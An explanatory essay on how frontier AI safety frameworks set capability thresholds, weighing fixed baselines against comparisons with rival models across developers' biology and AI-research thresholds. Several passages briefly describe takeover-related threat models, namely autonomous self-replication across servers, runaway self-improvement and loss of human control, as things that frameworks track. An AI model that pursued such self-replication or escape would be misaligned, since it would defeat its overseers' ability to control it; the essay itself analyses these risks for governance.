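# Absolute and relative capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

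## What capability thresholds are and what they are compared with

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if one of its models has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed before the end of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve developers had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All the frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate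 Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and describe its thresholds. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commit to defining risk tiers in terms of what a model can do.

Most frontier AI safety frameworks center on capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. The most common abilities are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

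A description like "gives significant help with a biological weapon" doesn't specify what the help is compared with. Some developers compare the model with the tools available in a particular past year, others with AI systems already on the market. A threshold can also refer to what defenders can withstand. A model that would have alarmed a biosecurity expert in 2022 may add very little to what anyone can download today, so the choice of comparison can determine whether its developer must still apply the strong safeguards.

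### The if-then rule

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reduces the frameworks to two components. The developer states in advance the conditions under which proceeding without extra protection could be too dangerous, and commits to adding that protection or stopping if those conditions arise. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a simple version of this rule. It grouped safeguards into graded packages called AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the ordinary package and ASL-3 as the stronger one. Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 sufficed, or if the model had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

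OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels. According to the excerpts that METR collected, a model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These levels come from the April 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The old rule still applied two weeks later, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

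In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave two reasons for writing the rule down beforehand. Some safeguards take a long time to build, so a developer that waits until a dangerous model exists will not have them ready in time. And without a threshold set in advance, the developer has to improvise a trade-off between benefits and risks for each finished model. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also gives the clearest short account of why thresholds usually concern capability.

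### Why capability stands in for risk

People ultimately care about risk, which safety standards define by the likelihood and severity of a harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI by risk budgets, combines the two into expected harm over a stated period. It multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adds up the results. A developer could in principle cap this expected harm. Aviation regulators do something similar when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

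The Frontier Model Forum calls such ceilings risk thresholds and acknowledges that they are the most directly linked to what happens in society. But the risks are hard to estimate because frontier AI lacks the long accident records and well-understood failure modes that aviation has. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how many expected deaths are acceptable in exchange for the benefits, a decision the Forum thinks developers should not make alone.

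The compute threshold is at the other end. It is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, and anyone with the training records can check it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let a small model do what only a large one could do before, and many large models are not dangerous. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

Capability thresholds fall between the two. A tester can check whether a model gives clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen without having to estimate how many people would follow them. The Forum's brief mentions one other type, the outcome-based threshold, which it credits to Meta. Under this approach, a developer starts from a catastrophe and a set of scenarios leading to it, then assesses whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies,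 and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on them as the current best practice among developers.

A capability threshold is an imperfect stand-in for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges. The paper recommends that developers use risk estimates to decide where to set capability thresholds, but few have done so in a way outsiders can follow. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for this definition but notes that nothing explicitly connects the company's capability thresholds to that level of harm.

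A capability threshold also leaves out most of the conditions that determine how dangerous an ability is. The same ability is more dangerous when anyone can use it than when only a hundred vetted laboratories can, and less dangerous where vaccines become available quickly or software gets patched. For this reason, *CENTRY* argues that risk is not a property of a model in isolation.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

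Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of a harm, whoever's model contributes to it. Marginal risk is the part that one model adds. To state it, one needs a baseline, meaning a description of the world without the model. Write *B* for that world, *M* for the model, and *R* for the risk in a given world. Then

$$\text{marginal risk of } M \text{ relative to } B = R(B + M) - R(B)$$

The formula is simple subtraction, but the answer depends heavily on *B*. Suppose that a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of succeeding somewhere in a given year if attackers have only the tools of 2021. Adding one new model to that world, and nothing else, raises the chance to 3%. Meanwhile, other developers have already released models that are about as good, and these have brought the chance in the real world to 3% by themselves. The new model arrives on top of them and takes it to 3.1%. Relative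 to the tools of 2021, its marginal risk is two percentage points. Relative to the AI systems already available, it is a tenth of a point. The absolute risk after the release is 3.1%, and none of these figures contradicts another. (The numbers are invented, and they treat every successful attack as equally harmful.)

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than with the baseline tools alone. In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers works on a task with the model, another works without it, and the researchers compare the results. Uplift is only one component of marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to the world as a whole. A model could give a large uplift on a task that nobody wants to misuse, or that defenders can easily foil, and add hardly any risk.

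Developers prefer marginal risk to absolute risk partly because they can sometimes measure it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for their absolute risk to be estimated reliably, but that a comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. Measuring marginal risk still requires a baseline, which is an estimate of the risk without the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to get it. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each step for attackers who use no language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. They then estimate what the models change. The paper makes an exception for scenarios in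 which humans lose control of an AI system, because these have no such baseline.

### The possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list four baselines, and the wording of some thresholds supplies a fifth.

- Human performance. A tester asks whether a model can carry out AI research as well as an expert does.
- The tools of a past year. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a novice would get beyond the tools available in 2021.
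- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version.
- The best AI system already available, which may belong to a competitor. Microsoft asks what its model adds to current tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.
- Current defences. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity speaks of attacks on "well-protected systems".

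The most important property of a baseline is whether it changes over time. The tools available in 2021 are a fixed baseline. Human performance is nearly fixed if the people in the comparison work without AI, but not if they are experts using the latest models. The best available system changes with every release, and a developer's previous model changes each time that developer releases a new one. Defences can get stronger as people patch software or weaker as people neglect it.

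*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* draws a similar line between a baseline without modern AI systems and one that includes the most risk-enabling models already released. Its review of the published policies found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they meant. A baseline can also be ambiguous if it specifies the available tools but not other conditions. OpenAI's biology threshold names the tools of 2021 but does not specify whether the evaluator should also assume the public health systems of 2021.

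### Most "absolute" thresholds contain a comparison

A threshold such as "helps a novice make a known biological weapon" is implicitly a comparison, although it is usually classed as absolute rather than relative. A novice with a library card and a search engine could already get some of the way, so the evaluator has to subtract that part to find out what the model contributes. Some frameworks make the comparison explicit: OpenAI specifies the year of its baseline, and Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a baseline without generative AI.

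Such a threshold seems absolute because the subtracted part never changes. With *B* fixed, the formula above depends only on *M*, so rival releases don't affect the result, and a model that crosses the threshold in 2026 would also cross it in 2030. This is useful, but it does not limit absolute risk. In the invented example, the two-point figure stays the same however many other models are released, while the total risk depends on what the whole industry does.

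The frameworks' terminology makes the distinction between absolute and marginal risk harder to follow. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it described the previous version as a commitment to reduce its "models' absolute risk levels", and contrasted this with the overall level of risk, which depends on many developers. The risk from one company's models, counted without regard to other developers' models, is closer to marginal risk over a fixed baseline than to absolute risk as defined above.

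Some thresholds require no comparison with a baseline, because they name a task that a model either can or cannot perform. The standard example is autonomous replication, in which a model could copy itself across servers, manage its own operation there and earn the money to pay for it. A tester can check for this ability without asking what a novice could have done in 2021. A single framework can use both kinds of threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps novices relative to a past year, while one way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to complete the full production of a biological threat, using connected laboratory equipment and without human intervention.

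The difficulty of a task still depends on its setting, though. A model can copy itself onto a server more easily if the server's owner is careless about security. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes developers for often not specifying whether a threshold concerns the model's raw ability or its ability in particular circumstances, such as when an expert attacker uses it against a hardened target. If a task is defined by "well-protected" targets, the threshold depends partly on how well targets are protected.

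### Where in a framework a comparison can enter

A developer can use a baseline to define a threshold, but it can also make a comparison later, when it decides what safeguards to require or, after that, whether to go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) separates a threshold for dangerous ability from a threshold for whether a model with safeguards is acceptable to train further or deploy. It helps to split the second stage in two, because choosing safeguards and accepting the remaining risk are different decisions.

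A model might be able to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen when an open-weight model with the same ability is already available.

If the threshold is defined relative to a baseline that includes available AI, the new model provides no uplift and so has not crossed the threshold. The condition in the if-then rule is therefore not met, and the framework imposes no further duty on the developer. Meta's 2025 framework worked roughly like this at its highest level, which a model reached only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model.

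A competitor clause applies the comparison to the safeguards. The model still crosses the threshold and the developer has to treat it as dangerous, but the developer may use weaker safeguards than the framework normally requires. OpenAI's clause would require it to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's May 2025 policy combined a competitor clause, which is a moving comparison, with a fixed one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic judged a model's abilities against a 2023 baseline but reserved the right to reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

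The final decision is about the risk that remains after the developer has built safeguards, since no filter catches everything. The developer can compare this remaining risk with a fixed limit or with the risk that the open-weight model already poses. The second test is much easier to pass. Society's defences can also count at this stage, as the Frontier Model Forum includes societal resilience among the factors developers weigh when judging whether a deployment is acceptable.

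Distinguishing these places resolves some apparent disagreements about what developers do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* states that most frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art. This describes how Meta and Microsoft define their thresholds, and perhaps how Amazon does, though its phrase "existing tools" may or may not include other AI models. It does not describe the biology thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or how Anthropic assessed capabilities in 2025. Those three companies used fixed baselines to decide whether a model was dangerous, and considered other developers' conduct when deciding how strongly to protect it.

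## The case for fixed thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research that do not change when a competitor releases a better model. These thresholds differ more than they appear to. Each has up to four parts: who the model helps, what they can then do, how much harm could follow, and what the evaluator compares the help with. A change in any one part can decide whether a given model crosses the threshold.

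The texts compared here are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI is rewriting.

### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon and deploying it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
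| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing, testing, formulating and spreading a new agent without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | More likely and more frequent terror attacks | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
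| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole production by itself | Possibly millions of deaths | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

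OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's beginner are both people with some technical training, not members of the general public. Anthropic's beginner has to be able to deploy the weapon, while OpenAI's only has to create it. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, so everything a chatbot contributes counts as uplift. The baseline also gives the hypothetical novice unlimited access to the older tools, which slightly lowers the measured uplift because saving the novice a subscription fee doesn't count. OpenAI uses the same year when it decides which dangers to track. A harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, or at that cost, or with that little skill, using existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an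 example) and no frontier AI.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, repeats the High threshold and illustrates the kind of help it covers. In the illustration, the model gives information similar to what a subject-matter expert would provide in conversation, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and which lets them troubleshoot successfully. The illustration omits the threshold's baseline year, so an evaluator who took "open internet" to mean today's internet would be using a different baseline from the threshold's.

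Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI but does not name a date. If a cheap, reliable benchtop DNA synthesiser went on sale in 2028, it would become part of Google's baseline, because it is not generative AI, but not part of OpenAI's. So Google's threshold does not move when other developers release better chatbots, but it can still move as other biotechnology improves.

A footnote to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold sets the AI of 2023 as the reference point. The main text describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons. Without the footnote, if other companies' models made that expertise common, a developer could argue that its own new model replaced nothing scarce. The non-novel threshold has no such footnote. Its phrase "significantly help" implies a baseline, and Anthropic used a 2023 baseline in its May 2025 policy, but the current wording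 leaves the reader to infer it. The omission has had no visible effect, because Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" the strong ASL-3 safeguards for this threshold anyway, but it could allow a fixed threshold to become a moving one without any change to the text.

Google's threshold comes closest to being a risk threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds depend on whether a certain kind of person could do a certain thing. An evaluator applying Google's standard of "additional expected harm" must also estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

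### AI research

In the thresholds for AI research, the actor is the developer rather than a terrorist, and the harm is indirect. OpenAI worries that new capabilities would arrive faster than its oversight could handle. Anthropic adds that all the other threats on its list would then develop very quickly.

Under Anthropic's February 2026 wording, its threshold would be crossed when a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. That wording is no longer in force. Under the July 2026 text, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration".

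For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

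"Twice the rate" is easy to misread. Anthropic's example supposes that in a normal year the computation used for training triples and the efficiency of the algorithms also triples, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two normal years therefore give

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

and a year at double the rate is one with an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough. Suppose it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which is optimistic, and left the supply of computing power alone. Then the year's growth would be 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half normal years' worth. Readers had taken the February wording both ways, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the rate of progress and not productivity.

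Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated "from historical rates", but it doesn't specify which years are historical. If progress sped up by 30% a year, it would be more than twice as fast after three years, yet an evaluator who kept adding the latest year to the baseline might never see a dramatic jump. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing progress with the fastest AI-free stretch on record, which excludes years in which AI did much of the work. OpenAI avoids it by using 2024 as its baseline.

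Anthropic's threshold would also not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grew and overall progress kept to its usual pace. Anthropic decided this in the July revision, reasoning that the speed-up and the slowdown might continue to cancel out, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That's defensible as a forecast, but it means a company could depend on AI for most of its research and still be below the threshold.

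OpenAI has two levels here. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace holding for several months.

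A fivefold speed-up is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, even allowing for some difference in what they measure. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement requires only stronger security, while its Critical threshold requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's upper threshold is close to Anthropic's staff-replacement test. The model must be able to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable" total cost. A model that could do the research at four times the cost of the staff would probably meet Anthropic's test but not Google's. Google's lower threshold requires that the model "has been used" to accelerate research, so a model that could do this but hasn't yet been put to work doesn't meet it.

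### Why fix the bar in advance

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a company can set it before a dangerous model exists. At that point, nobody at the company knows exactly which launch the threshold will delay, so people can set it by asking what would be dangerous. Once the model is finished, the company has spent the money, customers are waiting, and everyone involved in the decision knows which answer would cost the company more. OpenAI made a version of this point when it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said it had published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near such capabilities, so that it could plan what to do when they emerged.

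A developer can also write down a relative threshold in advance, but this commits it only to a formula whose values have to be filled in later. Someone must judge which rival models count as available, how capable they are, and how well their safeguards work. Those judgements have to be made in the weeks before a release, when the pressure is greatest. A fixed threshold still requires a judgement about whether the developer's own model has the capability, which can be hard, but it doesn't require judgements about other developers' models.

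A fixed threshold also makes a retreat visible. Anthropic's board must approve any change to its policy, and the company must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. To tolerate a more dangerous model, Anthropic would have to change the policy publicly. Under a moving threshold, the tolerated level of danger can rise every month without any change to the text. I think critics of fixed thresholds underrate this advantage, which remains even when a developer rewrites its rules.

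It is harder to show that advance commitment has changed what companies build. Anthropic says its policy worked as a "forcing function", a public target that made several parts of the company do difficult work they might otherwise have put off. This is a self-assessment, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

A drawback of setting thresholds early is that developers know less when they set them. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic later put it. They can now browse the web, run code and use computers. Some early thresholds were misplaced. In 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint after concluding that the abilities it had described did not call for the stronger safeguards. Such mistakes are a good reason to move a threshold when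 its author learns something about the danger, but they don't justify moving one because a competitor has released a product.

Even with a fixed threshold, a developer can weaken what it promises to do when a model reaches it. In March 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy still lists capability thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do at each one from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

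Fixed thresholds also make results comparable across years. If OpenAI tests one model in 2025 and another in 2027, both against the tools of 2021, anyone can see whether the models have become more dangerous. With a moving baseline, "no significant uplift" could describe a harmless model in 2024 and a very capable one in 2027. A developer that reported only results against a moving baseline could publish reassuring findings every year while its models' abilities kept rising.

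Fixed thresholds are also easier for outsiders to check, at least in biology. A university group could run an uplift trial on people with basic technical training without knowing anything about other companies' unreleased systems. The AI research thresholds are harder to check because they depend on what Anthropic's whole research staff does or how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, which only those companies know. Google DeepMind plans to draw on information about its own progress when it assesses these levels, because it thinks no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by requiring at least one outside reviewer to receive a nearly complete risk report and comment on it publicly if a model crosses its AI research threshold and the company redacts much of the published version.

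Finally, a fixed threshold does not change with what rivals do. If competition leads a developer to weaken its safeguards, the finding that the model is dangerous still stands. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of other developers' models. Readers can then disagree with the company about which of these facts should determine the safeguards.

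### When every new model crosses

All new frontier models will eventually exceed a fixed threshold. Anthropic already describes the safeguards for its non-novel weapons threshold as something to "maintain or improve" rather than introduce. Once every new model exceeds a threshold, testing whether the next one does yields no information. A model that lets one novice in fifty succeed and a model that lets one in two succeed could both be on the same side of the threshold, although the difference between them would matter a great deal.

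The usual reply is to add a higher threshold, as Anthropic does with its threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI does with its Critical level. OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical covers those that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Even when all the latest models are High, it is still useful to know which are Critical.

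This works only as long as there is a higher threshold. Google DeepMind has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The lower level helps to spot danger earlier but doesn't distinguish between the most capable models. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for its next safety level before it reached the current one. It dropped the promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

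A higher threshold also doesn't capture differences in capability between the two thresholds. A model could become much better at coaching a novice through a known recipe without coming close to helping an expert invent a new pathogen. A developer can address this by reporting how much uplift it found, as well as whether the model crossed a threshold.

Another option is a continuous scale, which doesn't run out of levels. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a series of industry-wide capability thresholds, with developers showing that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so it could supplement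 the biology thresholds but hardly replace them. The proposed limits also aren't entirely fixed, because OpenAI would let them change as safety techniques and human capabilities improve.

The more serious objection is that old thresholds can require safeguards against help that people can get elsewhere. Filters sometimes refuse legitimate biologists, and monitoring takes computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%. Protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if a thief could download an equally capable model for free. Google DeepMind accepts this last point and may lower its recommended security when comparable public models have weaker protection. Some of the other drawbacks are avoidable. Anthropic, for instance, exempts trusted users from certain filters, so a vaccine laboratory need not face restrictions meant for strangers.

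California's Senate Bill 53 distinguishes information available from other AI models from information available elsewhere, a distinction the objection tends to blur. The statute defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, which OpenAI's compliance document describes as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It then excludes risk from information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A model's answer can therefore be excused because similar information is in a textbook or on a public website, but not because a rival's chatbot also provides it. The baseline still moves as the public record grows, and it is unclear how the exclusion treats a web page that somebody wrote with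 a chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, whereas a model that diagnoses why a particular experiment failed gives help that no textbook offers in the same form.

Defenders of fixed thresholds can also question whether permanent safeguards are a defect. Seat-belt rules are still useful even though every car on sale can go fast enough to kill its driver. Similarly, if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, that ability is as dangerous in 2030 as it was in 2025 unless vaccines, screening of DNA orders or some other defence has improved in the meantime. On this view, a threshold that every developer crosses becomes a general standard instead of a warning.

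The claim that the same help is "available elsewhere" is often loose, too. The other model may be less capable or harder to use, and if it runs on a company's servers, that company can add safeguards later. Only an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. The reply is weakest when an open-weight model gives the same help and takes no more skill to run. The filter then inconveniences honest users and delays an attacker by little more than the time it takes to download the other model. Someone who still wants the filter has to argue that even this small obstacle stops some attackers, or that a developer shouldn't supply such help itself, whatever others do.

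## The case for comparison with other AI systems

The best-known argument for counting only the danger that a model adds comes from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging the danger of publishing a model's weights by the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, with closed models or older technologies such as web search as the baseline. Some of the paper's 25 authors come from organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. If a chatbot explains how a pathogen spreads, and a search engine finds the same explanation in a minute, the chatbot's answer is poor evidence that publishing its weights made anyone less safe.

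Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much risk already exists without open models and which defences already work against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add and asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues thought the debate had been so heated because earlier studies had each covered different steps and made different assumptions.

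Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Given this lack of evidence, the marginal risk could still be high. They did judge it to be low in some cases, including the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, where people already had experience with earlier tools. That judgement concerned the open models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and society's defences changed. By September 2026, OpenAI had classed Astra, a closed model, as Critical for cybersecurity, so reassuring findings like this can quickly become outdated.

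In that debate, the open model was being assessed for risk and closed models were part of the baseline. Frontier safety frameworks usually reverse these roles, with a developer asking what its new closed model adds to what existing open-weight models already provide. Open-weight models make an especially firm baseline because nobody can take them back, so any help they give an attacker today will still be available next year. Their developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing the weights, but people who have copies can keep and share them. They can also run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they ask, and retrain it to remove its refusals.

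### Thresholds that depend on other models

Meta's 2025 framework made the comparison through the word "uniquely". A model reached the highest risk level, and Meta would stop developing it, if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. A model that gave significant help towards a scenario without making it possible was one level lower, and Meta would not release it.

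Taken literally, "uniquely" means that only the first model with a dangerous ability can reach the highest level. If a second company finishes an equally capable model a month later, that model doesn't qualify. If two companies finish at the same time, each can argue that its model isn't unique because the other's is equally capable. The test is useful while one company's decision can still prevent a catastrophe, but of little use once several companies have the same ability.

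OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is whether a harm is "net new" compared with what is possible without frontier AI. A harm that only AI makes possible therefore stays "net new" for OpenAI however many companies release models that enable it. Under Meta's test, the same harm could stop being unique once a second model enabled it.

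Microsoft's framework is less categorical because its comparison with current tools is only one part of a broader risk assessment. An equally capable open-weight model would therefore favour a lower rating but not guarantee one. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or "existing tools". If those tools include other companies' chatbots, Amazon's threshold rises as more capable ones are released. Otherwise, it is closer to Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI.

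A developer using this kind of relative threshold never has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, since the baseline already includes the rival's model.

### Safeguards that depend on other developers

A comparison with rivals is easiest to justify for security against theft, because nobody needs to steal a model if a better one is free to download. Google DeepMind already allows for one in this case.

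The European Union's Code of Practice applies this reasoning in an exemption from its security requirements. Signatories must protect a model against theft unless it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. A model that equals the public one still needs protection, and the developer of an exempt model must still meet the Code's other duties to reduce risk.

The same argument is weaker for misuse filters. A thief who can steal a model's weights can also download and run an open-weight model, but many chatbot users could not. Kapoor and colleagues note that expertise and the cost of computing power can remain barriers even when the weights are public. A filter on an easy-to-use product can therefore still stop some people from misusing it after an equally capable open-weight model has been released.

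OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to change any of its safeguards in response to a competitor, but OpenAI set several conditions. Suppose another developer releases a model that reaches the High threshold for biology with no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to go through these steps:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened, which requires evidence about both the rival's model and its safeguards.
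2. It assesses whether lowering its own safeguards would "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and goes ahead only if the answer is no.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Any change also applies only to the area where the rival created the danger, so a rival's biology model without safeguards would give OpenAI no reason to relax its own safeguards against cyberattacks.

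The second condition is the most demanding. It is a marginal-risk test, and it prevents OpenAI from using the clause simply to copy a careless rival. For example, the clause covers systems that another company has developed but not released. The public can't use such a system, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that relaxing the filters on its own public product made no difference.

The fourth condition limits OpenAI less when the rival has been less careful. If the rival runs its model behind good filters, OpenAI has to do better. But if the rival publishes the weights, it can't enforce any filters, so almost anything OpenAI does counts as "more protective".

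The framework also contains a less conspicuous comparison. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments of models that have crossed the same thresholds. The conditions above apply when OpenAI adjusts the safeguards it requires, but they don't clearly apply to these ordinary decisions, so a rival's release could affect the outcome without any public announcement. OpenAI is currently rewriting the framework and could change both passages.

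### Anthropic's path to version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its own restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

The condition became much easier to meet in October 2024. In a footnote to that year's policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest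 significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

This clause was looser than the one OpenAI wrote six months later. Anthropic didn't have to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously or stay safer than the rival, and it could act before the rival had passed the threshold. But OpenAI's clause has no equivalent of Anthropic's duty to press for regulation. If every developer has a reason to relax because of the others, regulation is one of the few ways to change that for all of them at once.

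The May 2025 policy kept the footnote unchanged and included a second comparison with other systems in its requirements for the ASL-3 safeguards. To pass, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". This test had no baseline date, unlike Anthropic's capability assessment, which used a 2023 baseline. As other companies released better models, the same help getting through Anthropic's filters would add less to what attackers already had, so the test would become easier to pass.

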